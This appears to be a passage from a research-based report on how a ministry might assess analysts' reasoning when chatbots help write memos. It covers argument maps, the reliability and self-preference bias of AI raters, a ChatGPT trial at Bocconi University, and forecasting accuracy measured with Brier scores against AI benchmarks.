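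We would expect this from the two maps of the grain paragraph. Raters can read an author's stated claims, but each rater has to invent the missing ones, and a badly chosen premise can make the same argument look foolish or sound. Twardy noticed that students often supplied a premise much stronger than the author could have meant. Analysts write for readers who know the subject, so they probably leave more unsaid in professional memos than ten-year-olds do in essays, and raters may agree less about the memos.

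### What a map score is evidence of

Some evidence connects maps with other measures of ability. Lynch and colleagues mention earlier work in which features of students' LARGO maps correlated with their scores on a standardised reasoning test and their years in law school. *The Diagnosticity of Argument Diagrams* (Lynch, 2014) found that students' diagrams could predict their essay grades. However, knowledge of the subject would raise both a map score and an essay grade.

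Rapanta and Walton (2016), in *The Use of Argument Maps as an Assessment Tool in Higher Education*, argue that teachers can use maps to help assess students' argument skills. Few studies have tested how well this works. Only nine of the 45 studies reviewed in *Charting the field* used maps as their main outcome. The review found no standard way to score maps and warned that subjective scoring could favour students taught in a particular style.

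Skill with the notation is one likely source of such bias. Twardy saw maps so bad that he doubted they reflected what students understood, and he suspected that the same students would have shown more understanding in an essay. A beginner may see that two facts work together but not know how to draw it. Map scores would then rise after a mapping course even if nobody reasoned better. If the ministry wants to compare analysts who use a chatbot with analysts who don't, it should first teach both groups to map.

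### When an AI can draw the map

Language models can now produce maps from ordinary text. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a system that identifies the parts of an argument and their relations, then represents them as a graph. The result depends partly on the instructions. A prompt in *Graphionale* (2026) requires the model to give every premise its own arrow and never to show opposition. A model that followed it would turn the grain paragraph into something like Map B without the objection, and a rater might mistake the effects of the prompt for bad reasoning.

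A faithful map drawn by an AI can still help a rater judge a memo. But an AI that fills in missing premises can make the memo look better reasoned than it is. The argument in Map A depends heavily on the premise about governments facing elections, and nothing in the paragraph shows that the analyst had thought about it. Raters need to see which premises the AI added, and should not give the analyst credit for them.

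An argument map that the analyst submits herself is now weak evidence of how she reasons. In *GroundWork* (2026), an AI proposes parts of an argument and experts decide which to accept. The study found that similar argument structures could result from very different reasoning and very different divisions of labour between the person and the AI. An analyst who weighed every premise could submit the same map as one who clicked "accept" each time.

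### Asking the analyst to defend or repair it

The ministry could learn more by questioning the analyst about her map in a supervised session without AI. LARGO prompted students to explain particular choices, but as a teaching aid rather than a test. An analyst who drew Map A should be able to say why she connected bread prices and the election.

A manager could also change a fact, such as moving the election to next year. On Map A, the only supporting reason no longer holds, so the analyst should now think restrictions much less likely. On Map B, the reason about bread prices still holds, so a smaller change would make sense. The manager can check whether the analyst's answer fits her own map without deciding which map is correct, which avoids the main cause of disagreement between raters.

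Repairing a faulty map is easier to score. The manager could take a sound map, turn an objection into a supporting reason, and ask the analyst to find the mistake. The change has to be a mistake on any fair reading, so splitting the two premises of Map A wouldn't work. Some maps should contain no mistake, because otherwise an analyst could score well just by being suspicious of everything.

None of the studies above tested whether questions like these can distinguish people who reasoned for themselves from people who accepted an AI's map. An analyst could also study the AI's map beforehand and defend it well. That would be evidence that she understands the argument, which may be all the ministry needs before it relies on her memo, but it wouldn't show that she could have built the argument herself. To test that, the manager would have to give her a new question and let her draw the map alone.

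## Scoring by AI, and scoring text that AI helped to write

Rating memos takes skilled people a lot of time. The fifteen people who tested the intelligence rubric in Melbourne each scored about 16 short reports a day, while a language model can apply a rubric to hundreds of memos in an hour. A ministry that uses an AI to score memos needs to know whether the AI scores reasoning well. If its analysts also write with chatbots, the ministry has to work out whether it is scoring the analysts' reasoning or the chatbots'.

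### How closely AI raters match human ones

Peczuh and colleagues tested how well AI models score six subskills of critical thinking. Seven graduate students used a five-level rubric to score 500 argumentative essays by American school pupils. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same rubric, either alone or with a few scored examples of each level. They also trained two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and ModernBERT, on most of the scored essays and tested them on the rest.

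They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works much like weighted kappa. GPT-5 reached 0.49 with the rubric alone and 0.54 with examples, ModernBERT reached 0.54, and Llama reached 0.61. These are the results for the best version of Llama:

| Subskill | Agreement among human coders | Llama's agreement with human scores | Llama's exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising multiple sources | 1.00 | 0.74 | 78% |
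| Evaluating the strength of evidence | 0.68 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Using counterarguments | 0.70 | 0.32 | 47% |
| Relying on facts over opinions | 0.57 | 0.56 | 49% |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.75 | 0.38 | 61% |
| Avoiding logical fallacies | 0.79 | 0.41 | 50% |

The human figures are rough, because they come from four coders and only ten essays.

Llama's overall figure of 0.61 narrowly passed the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set for their human coders. But the figures for the six subskills average 0.44, and only one of them passes. The overall figure is probably higher because it pools the subskills. Most essays scored low on synthesising sources and in the middle on evidence, so a model can raise its overall figure just by giving low scores on the subskills where most essays score low.

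The subskill that passed was also the easiest to score. Of the 500 essays, 455 cited one source or none, and their level depended only on the number of citations. Judging how well pupils evaluated their evidence is much closer to what a ministry wants from a rater. On that subskill, 363 essays had the same middle level, and Llama gave that level to nearly every essay. It was right 77% of the time but could hardly tell good evaluation from bad.

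Llama scored one essay about exploring Venus too high because it gave too much weight to the number of citations and missed contradictions in the conclusion. It did almost as well without the rubric's descriptions of each level (0.60) as with them, which suggests that it had learned what high-scoring essays look like rather than how to apply the rubric. But on subskills it had not seen in training, agreement was about 0.42 with the descriptions and close to zero without them.

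Models newer than GPT-5 may do better, but the ministry would still have to test any AI rater on its own memos, one criterion at a time.

The result can also depend on which human rater the researchers compare the AI with. *Using Multivariate G-Theory to Examine Rater and Source Effects*, a paper from the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, describes a study of 17 trainee teachers in Colombia and Switzerland who thought aloud while working on a migration policy task. One person rated them from video, while another person and an AI each rated the transcripts.

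| Pair of raters | Dependability, Colombia | Dependability, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript rater and AI | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Video rater and AI | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Dependability is a measure of reliability that also counts differences in how strictly raters score. By this measure, the same AI was excellent when paired with one human rater and poor when paired with the other. The AI and the transcript rater had the same information, and both found more signs of critical thinking than the video rater did, but that doesn't show they were right. If the AI learned from the transcript rater's scores, that would explain some of their agreement. With only ten students in one country and seven in the other, the differences between countries may be due to chance.

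### Why AI raters can agree and be wrong

Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment* that in *comparative judgement* of children's writing, AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do. They run a company that sells this kind of AI judging, but they say agreement isn't enough, because an AI could get highly reproducible results simply by measuring the length of essays.

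Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, which averaging can't remove. Averaging thirty of a model's scores for the same memo reduces the random variation, but the result still reflects the model's preferences. Different models may share preferences too, since developers train them on much of the same text.

Instructions can also make AI raters consistent at measuring the wrong thing. With one prompt in *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026) had a model rate how ethically a text persuades by counting words such as "we" and "our". Any model that counts correctly would give the same scores every time. They argue that researchers should examine AI ratings with the statistical models used for exams, as well as check whether the ratings agree. They also included a few texts of gibberish, a simple test that any ministry could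 copy.

A common standard for AI raters is that they should agree with a human as well as a second human does. This is too lenient if the AI's scores contain less random noise than a person's. Suppose two human raters' scores correlate at $r_{HH}$ and two AI raters' scores at $r_{AA}$. The correlation between a human and an AI should then be about

$$r_{HA} = \rho\sqrt{r_{HH}\, r_{AA}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between what the human raters have in common and what the AI raters have in common. If humans correlate at 0.4 and AIs at 0.9, and both respond to the same quality ($\rho = 1$), then a human and an AI should correlate at 0.6. If the ministry finds only 0.4, an AI agrees with a human as well as two humans agree with each other, but $\rho$ is 0.67, which means the AI raters consistently respond to something that the human raters don't.

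In *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) judged four models by the human standard. Together, the models scored 200 speeches from the UK House of Commons. On a statistic that corrects for chance, their agreement with a trained coder was 0.74 for how well speakers justified their positions, compared with 0.78 between two coders. For how speakers dealt with counterarguments, both figures were 0.48. Each model scored every speech five times and the study used the middle scores, which left little random noise. By the reasoning above, the models should have agreed with the coder more than a second coder did.

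Christodoulou and Wheadon's figures show a similar gap. Two people agree on which of two pieces is better about 85% of the time, and an AI agrees with a person 82% to 83% of the time. If the AI judges valued exactly what people value but were more consistent, they should agree with a person at least 85% of the time. The gap is small, which supports Christodoulou and Wheadon's view that the AI broadly values the same things in children's writing as people do. They also have people make a tenth of the judgments, so that they would notice if the AI judged badly.

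### AI raters and AI-written text

A shared preference does the most damage when it favours one of the groups in a study, as it would if AI raters preferred AI-written text. This is hard to test for, because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a model ranks its own answers to medical questions with how other models rank the same answers. Every model tested ranked its own answers higher than the other models did. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it seems to come from something in the text itself.

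*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still favored their own answers when they scored with a rubric of specific criteria. On two of its task sets, one about health and one about programming, the preference was stronger for longer answers, perhaps because they are harder to check.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own output when judging, 9 were biased against it and 3 showed no clear bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of the apparent bias comes from judges that can't answer the question correctly themselves. A model that gets a maths problem wrong will often accept its own wrong solution, but it may accept another model's just as readily. After the researchers allowed for this, the bias almost disappeared on one set of maths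 problems. On a broad multiple-choice test, it remained statistically significant for 7 of 11 models.

When an AI rater scores memos, missing the same evidence as the analyst's chatbot is as bad as favouring the chatbot's output. If the chatbot overlooks the neighbour's election, a rater built on the same model will probably overlook it too and give the memo full marks for considering the evidence. The ministry should therefore use a rater from a different developer than the chatbot's. A different version from the same developer may not be enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the rater favoured the other model's output.

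### One trial, several winners

A trial at Bocconi University in Milan shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year students to recommend, in about 180 words, how the university could get its alumni to notice and buy its merchandise. The researchers randomly assigned 13 whole classes to ChatGPT access, training in causal reasoning, both or neither.

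The training was a short game with 12 questions that taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold (the *mechanism*), and say when a claim would fail (*falsifiability*). The other students got the same questions without explanations or feedback. Three trained master's students marked each recommendation from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from. Software measured the other qualities.

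The table gives each group's difference from the students who had neither, in standard deviations. The last column adds up the paper's separate estimates.

| Measure | Training only | ChatGPT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders' marks | −0.13 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Closeness to three experts' answers | −0.03 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Coherent logic | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| Explaining mechanisms | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.83 |
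| Saying when a claim would fail | 0.85 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| Number of ideas | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Difference from other students' ideas | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.47 |

A university that looked only at marks would conclude that ChatGPT improved students' thinking and that the training was a waste of time. It would conclude the opposite if it looked at how well students explained their claims. ChatGPT also comes out ahead when the measure is closeness to the experts, but the training comes out ahead on originality.

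The training could hardly have raised the marks, because the rubric had no criterion for reasoning. It gave credit for ideas such as using several channels to reach former students, offering discounts and making checkout easier. Among answers that were similar on the other measures, those that said more about when an idea might fail got slightly lower marks. Writers had only 180 words, so a sentence about a plan's limits may have left less room for detail about the plan.

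The software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compares the lists. Closeness to the experts doesn't measure correctness either, because a student with a good idea that none of the three experts had would look further from them.

The gains from training should also be interpreted cautiously. The training taught the same features that the software later checked for, and the researchers told trained students just before the task to remember what they had learned. The results show that students could apply the method to a new problem straight away, but not that they would reason better a month later.

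Four of the study's twelve authors worked for OpenAI at the time or did paid contract work for it, and OpenAI's models produced most of the software measures. GPT-5 scored each answer's reasoning 30 times, which makes the averages very stable but doesn't remove any bias toward text from a related model. A general bias toward ChatGPT's prose would probably have raised all three reasoning scores, but only coherent logic rose in the ChatGPT-only group. The researchers also registered their plan in advance and reported several measures on which ChatGPT alone had no effect.

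The students used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A current one might explain mechanisms without being asked, and the second column of the table could look quite different. Another limitation is that the study assigned whole classes to groups, and three of the groups had only three classes each. The effect of ChatGPT on marks is too large for this to matter much, but one unusually weak class could explain the small drop in marks after training.

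Asirvatham and colleagues also tried to separate substance from polish. When they adjusted for the number of ideas, coherent logic, sentence length and many other features, ChatGPT's effect on marks fell from 0.86 points to 0.36. They take the remaining effect as evidence that ChatGPT improved the content and not just the presentation. They may well be right, but the remaining effect could include kinds of polish that they didn't measure. The adjustment also removed the effect of some content, such as extra ideas.

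Graders agreed more about answers from students who had ChatGPT. The intraclass correlation was 0.53 for students with ChatGPT but no training, and 0.28 for students with neither. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that the assisted answers were easier to judge because they resembled expert ones. Alternatively, scores may have varied more in the ChatGPT group, where about one student in eight did not confirm that they had followed the instructions for using it. A wider spread of scores would raise the correlation even if the answers were no easier to judge.

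### When careful-looking text stops being evidence

Polish, clear structure and hedging used to be useful signs of good reasoning because they took effort. An analyst had to reread a memo to polish it, and might notice a gap in the argument. She had to work out which points belonged together before she could put them under sensible headings. She also had to think of a way she could be wrong before she could write a hedge such as "unless the river ports freeze early".

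Suppose half of the ministry's analysts consider alternatives carefully. Before chatbots, 60% of the careful analysts and 15% of the others might have included a section on alternatives. A manager who saw such a section could then be 80% sure that the analyst was careful, since

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15} = 0.80$$

If chatbots raise these shares to 95% and 85%, the manager can be only 53% sure after reading the same section. The section may be better written than before and more useful to the minister, but the manager learns very little about the analyst from it.

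The Bocconi results include a real example of this. Students with both the training and ChatGPT did more to say when their claims would fail than students with the training alone. ChatGPT may have helped them apply what they had learned, or they may have asked it to add some conditions and pasted in what it wrote. The finished text would look the same either way, and the trial didn't test students later without AI. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether students acquired any knowledge or merely obtained better answers. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) is less careful, stating that "students weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT".

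### Finding out what the analyst contributed

*Blind rating*, in which raters don't know who used AI, takes little effort and is worth doing. A study of fiction suggests that labels can change people's judgments. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, reports for a Russian technology site that 1,682 people rated AI-written stories as better and more engaging, especially when told that a person had written them. But blind raters can still see the style of a text, and the blind graders at Bocconi still gave much higher marks to the ChatGPT group. Blind rating makes it fairer to compare the texts, but doesn't show whether the person or the AI did the thinking.

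*Interaction logs* can show where an argument came from. If the analyst asked "What if the farmers' party wins?" and the chatbot then worked out the consequences, the idea was hers but the analysis was the chatbot's. If she typed "add counterarguments" and pasted the reply, both were the chatbot's. But logs don't show what she thought while reading, or whether she used a second chatbot on her phone. Collecting logs only from volunteers, as the Bocconi researchers did, is also a problem, because people who copied everything have a reason not to share theirs. The ministry would need to record all sessions on its own system and tell analysts in advance.

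Drafts are good evidence if the analyst writes the first one under supervision, without AI. Raters can then score it and the final version separately to see what changed once she had AI help. Unsupervised drafts are much weaker evidence, because a chatbot can write a rough draft with a few crossed-out ideas. Requiring a first draft also changes how people work. An analyst who has to commit to a view before opening the chatbot may think more than she normally would, so her scores may not reflect the quality of her ordinary memos.

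In an *oral defence*, the analyst answers questions about her memo without AI. The Bocconi researchers took a similar precaution when they had their three experts write their answers during an interview, so that they couldn't use a language model. A defence takes a lot of time, though, and favours people who speak confidently or are working in their first language. The study of trainee teachers suggests that all raters should work from the same kind of record. If one manager attends the defence and another reads the transcript, their scores may hardly agree.

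The ministry should also have the chatbot write perhaps twenty memos by itself, from the same question and sources, and mix them with the analysts' memos before blind rating. Suppose unaided analysts average 3.0, analysts with the chatbot 4.1 and the chatbot alone 4.0. Using the chatbot has raised the analysts' average by 1.1 points, but their memos score only 0.1 higher than the chatbot's own. If the chatbot alone averaged 4.4, the analysts would be making its work worse. The Bocconi trial had no such comparison, so we can't tell whether the students with ChatGPT, who averaged 3.07 out of 5, did better or worse than GPT-4o would have done alone.

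The twenty memos also show which arguments the chatbot produces by default. An argument that appears in none of them, such as one based on a call to a port official, probably came from the analyst. An argument that does appear in them could still be hers, since she may have thought of it herself. The comparison also depends on the prompt, because a poor one makes the analysts look better relative to the chatbot. The researchers should write the best prompt they can, and also test one that contains only the question, as a hurried analyst's might.

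An analyst who adds nothing to the chatbot's memo may still be a good reasoner who found nothing to change. To find out, the ministry would have to test her later on new questions, without the chatbot.

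## Forecasting accuracy as an alternative

A forecast can be scored against what happens, without a rater. If the grain memo gives an 80% chance that the neighbour will restrict exports before March, the ministry can check in March whether it did. Polished prose doesn't affect the result, and neither the analyst nor her chatbot could have looked up the answer.

The drawback is that the outcome tests only the answer, not the reasons behind it, so the ministry needs enough questions for better reasoning to show up as more right answers.

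### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions. If $f$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is $(f-o)^2$, and a forecaster's overall score is the average. Lower scores are better. An analyst who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An analyst who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

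Suppose she believes the chance is $p$. If she states $f$, she should expect to score

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] &= p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 \\ &= (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)\end{aligned}$$

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, so she gets the lowest expected score by stating what she believes. Statisticians call such a score *strictly proper*. The plain distance between $f$ and $o$ isn't proper. Someone who believes the chance is 70% would expect a distance of 0.42 if she said so, but only 0.30 if she stated 100%. The Brier score encourages honesty only if people care about their average score. In a contest with a single prize, someone may improve her chance of winning by stating a more extreme forecast than she believes.

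The score combines calibration with *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose three analysts forecast the same 100 events, and 50 of them happen:

| Analyst | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Boris | 80% for fifty events (40 happen), 20% for the rest (10 happen) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
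| Clara | 100% and 0% for the same two sets | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate, here 50%. The Brier score is the calibration error minus discrimination, plus a term that depends only on the overall rate (here 0.25).

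Clara's score could improve from 0.20 to 0.16 just by her expressing less certainty, without her getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A chatbot that advised everyone to be more cautious might have this effect, so the ministry should look at the two parts of the score separately.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose every event in a set has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. When an event happens, they score 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average advantage per question is

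$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01$$

The advantage swings by 0.20 depending on the outcome, so its standard deviation is $0.20 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.092$, about nine times the average. For the expected advantage to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the two forecasters need about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 320$$

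independent questions. Even then, the difference would be significant only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 660 questions.

After 30 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead 27% of the time. Nearly all forecasting tournaments have at least 30, according to *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. Larger differences in skill take fewer questions to detect. If the second forecaster had said 50% instead of 60%, about 80 questions would be enough. Superforecasters, the most accurate people in a series of US government tournaments, earned that label over seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

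Testing more people doesn't solve the problem if they all answer the same questions, because the same chance events affect everyone's scores. If a flood unexpectedly closes the border, everyone who happened to give a closure a high probability scores better. A trial with a thousand analysts and six questions can measure very precisely how they did on those six, but it provides much weaker evidence of how they would do on others.

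### Slow, related and hand-picked questions

A ministry that tries out a chatbot for three months may have to wait until next year for some of the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that tests AI systems and people on questions about the future, with some forecasts reaching ten years ahead. The ministry will have replaced the chatbot several times before those questions resolve.

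One way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to score people against the average forecast of a large crowd, which is usually fairly accurate. Himmelstein (2021) found that these early scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.66 with the eventual Brier scores. The early scores seemed to distinguish better among weak forecasters than among strong ones.

If the crowd's forecast is $c$, the expected Brier score is $(f-c)^2 + c(1-c)$, by the same algebra as before. The best strategy is then to copy the crowd, and an analyst who rightly disagrees with it scores worse. This is a bigger problem if much of the crowd consults the same chatbot, because an analyst could then get a good early score by using that chatbot too, even when it was wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes many people privately consulting a single source as a new form of social influence.

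Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. One drought can determine whether several countries restrict exports, what wheat costs in May and whether a minister resigns. If a set of 320 questions consists of 40 groups of eight, and the score differences within each group correlate at 0.5, the set provides only as much information as 71 independent questions. ForecastBench requires eight forecasts on each question built from a data series, for dates from a week to ten years away, and these forecasts are far from independent.

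People's scores also depend on which questions they answer. Someone who says 85% for events with a 95% chance can expect to score about 0.06, while someone who correctly says 70% for events with a 70% chance can expect 0.21. Analysts therefore need to answer the same questions, or the ministry has to compare each forecast with others on the same question.

Each question can give more information about a forecaster's accuracy if it asks for a quantity. With "How many tonnes will the neighbour export by March?", a scorer can tell a near miss from a wild guess, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no question about restrictions.

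### Better forecasts from a biased assistant

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) used questions of this kind to test whether AI helps people forecast. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people online to predict six numbers for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide and the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo. One group's version had instructions to follow well-established forecasting principles, such as starting from how often similar events have happened (the *base rate*). The other's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to give forecasts.

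The researchers measured the distance between each forecast and the true figure, and divided it by the spread of the control group's errors so that they could average across questions:

| Group | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good forecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Biased forecasting assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

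Across all six questions, the good assistant reduced errors by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. One question had a large effect on this result. It asked for Bitcoin's *hash rate*, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, which some people seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price. The median answer in the biased assistant's group was about 100,000 times higher than in the good assistant's group, and happened to be much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

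Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, so the evidence that the good assistant was better than the biased one is weaker than the evidence that both beat the control. The biased assistant's group had the most accurate median answers across all six questions, but the least accurate when that single question was dropped.

Both assistants may have improved forecasts simply by giving people a rough idea of the size of the numbers. Better reasoning is a less likely explanation, because the biased assistant, which was instructed to reason badly, also helped a lot. Few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day. When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly, its figure was 46% too high, which is still far better than a guess that is off by a factor of ten. An analyst who adopts such a figure will forecast better even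 if she has no idea where it came from.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing forecasts with the assistant may have made people think harder. That could be part of the explanation, but their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of being given a number, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also notes that the study doesn't isolate the cause. The experiment had no group without AI, so the 24% and 28% are gains over a weak chatbot that refused to forecast. All participants had their assistant throughout, so the results measure only assisted performance.

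The study found no sign that weaker forecasters benefited more than stronger ones. But the researchers measured skill with only three yes-or-no questions and people's guesses about what others would answer. One question asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world in the next few weeks, which is practically certain. With so few questions, many people could have ended up in the wrong half of the skill ranking by luck.

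### How AI compares with expert forecasters

GPT-4 Turbo was a poor forecaster by today's standards. When Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language models, which were only about as accurate as the median forecast of ordinary people.

By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar sites, which often concern one-off events. In April, superforecasters had still led the nearest AI on these questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according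 to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline has not been updated for two years. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

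Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having people and AI systems compete at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot in summer 2026, and a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind, so a ministry can't assume that every AI forecaster is good enough.

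Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general chatbots are about six months behind them. The evidence above better supports "equal" than "beat". The comparison with superforecasters hardly matters for the ministry, because most of its analysts aren't superforecasters and a good AI system will probably forecast better than they do.

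### When the score measures deference

Once the AI is the better forecaster, an analyst can improve her score just by moving towards its answer. Suppose her own forecasts typically miss the true probability by 20 percentage points and the AI's miss by 10, and their errors are unrelated. If her final forecast gives the AI a weight of $w$ and her own view a weight of $1-w$, the avoidable part of her expected Brier score is

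$$w^2(0.10)^2 + (1-w)^2(0.20)^2$$

The table compares her with a colleague whose own forecasts are as good as the AI's:

| Weight on the AI's forecast | Analyst who misses by 20 points | Colleague who misses by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0125 | 0.0050 |
| 80% | 0.0080 | 0.0068 |
| 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

When both work alone, the colleague scores 0.03 better than the weaker analyst. When both put 80% of the weight on the AI, the gap shrinks to 0.0012, and detecting it would take well over 4,000 questions if the true chances are around 70%. The weaker analyst can even outscore her colleague if she relies on the AI while he works alone. A ministry that ranked its staff by these scores would mostly be ranking them by how much they relied on the AI.

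The ministry may want deference, since it produces better forecasts. People who know when to disagree can gain a little more, which is why 80% deference is slightly better than 100% for the weaker analyst. But the assisted score alone isn't enough to tell whether she judged well how much to defer or just copied most of what she saw.

A pilot by Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, hints at the same problem. People in teams of three forecast events listed on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. Some teams could use one of four language models. Ming later sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100:

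| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 3.5 |

Scores on a measure of general cognitive ability correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.45 among people without AI, but only 0.10 among people with AI. We would expect a weaker correlation if forecasting accuracy with AI reflects something other than the person's own reasoning, but with so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

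Ming attributes the success of the nine best AI users to curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. That is possible, but they also scored higher on cognitive ability, and Ming didn't assign participants to different ways of working. They may also have had other help. Anyone who copied the Polymarket price would have scored about 3.5.

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters, mostly AI systems, had reliably beaten that price by August 2026, and 442 had scored worse. An analyst who reasons independently about such questions will therefore probably score lower than one who repeats the price.

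To learn how well the analyst forecasts on her own, the ministry has to record her forecasts before she sees the AI's or the market's. She may put less effort into them, though, if she knows she will see those later.

### What accurate forecasters write

If forecasting accuracy reflects reasoning, accurate forecasters should also explain their forecasts differently. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, using explanations that people wrote in IARPA's tournaments between 2010 and 2019. Software scored the texts for several features, and the researchers correlated each person's average scores with their accuracy.

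One feature was the use of a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases. In 2019, forecasters considered whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives at least a rough idea of how often such launches happen.

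Another feature was *dialectical complexity*, which is high when a writer works through conflicting considerations. In the grain memo, "however, the government broke the agreement two years ago" would add to it. "Moreover, bread prices are rising" would instead add to *elaborative complexity*, which is high when a writer gives many reasons for the same view.

| Feature of the explanation | Correlation with accuracy, 485 paid online workers | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
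|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The second column covers 1,948 yearly records of people in the research project that first identified superforecasters. Both features predicted accuracy better than the length of the explanation. This result and the correlation Marcoci and colleagues found between judged reasoning and correct answers support the idea that forecasting accuracy partly reflects reasoning. But even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy. The higher figures also come from a mixture of untrained individuals, trained teams and superforecasters. The training included instructions to use comparison classes, and the teams and superforecasters differed from the untrained individuals in many ways besides how they reasoned.

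The results also show a weakness of self-reports. In one year, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of what they wrote.

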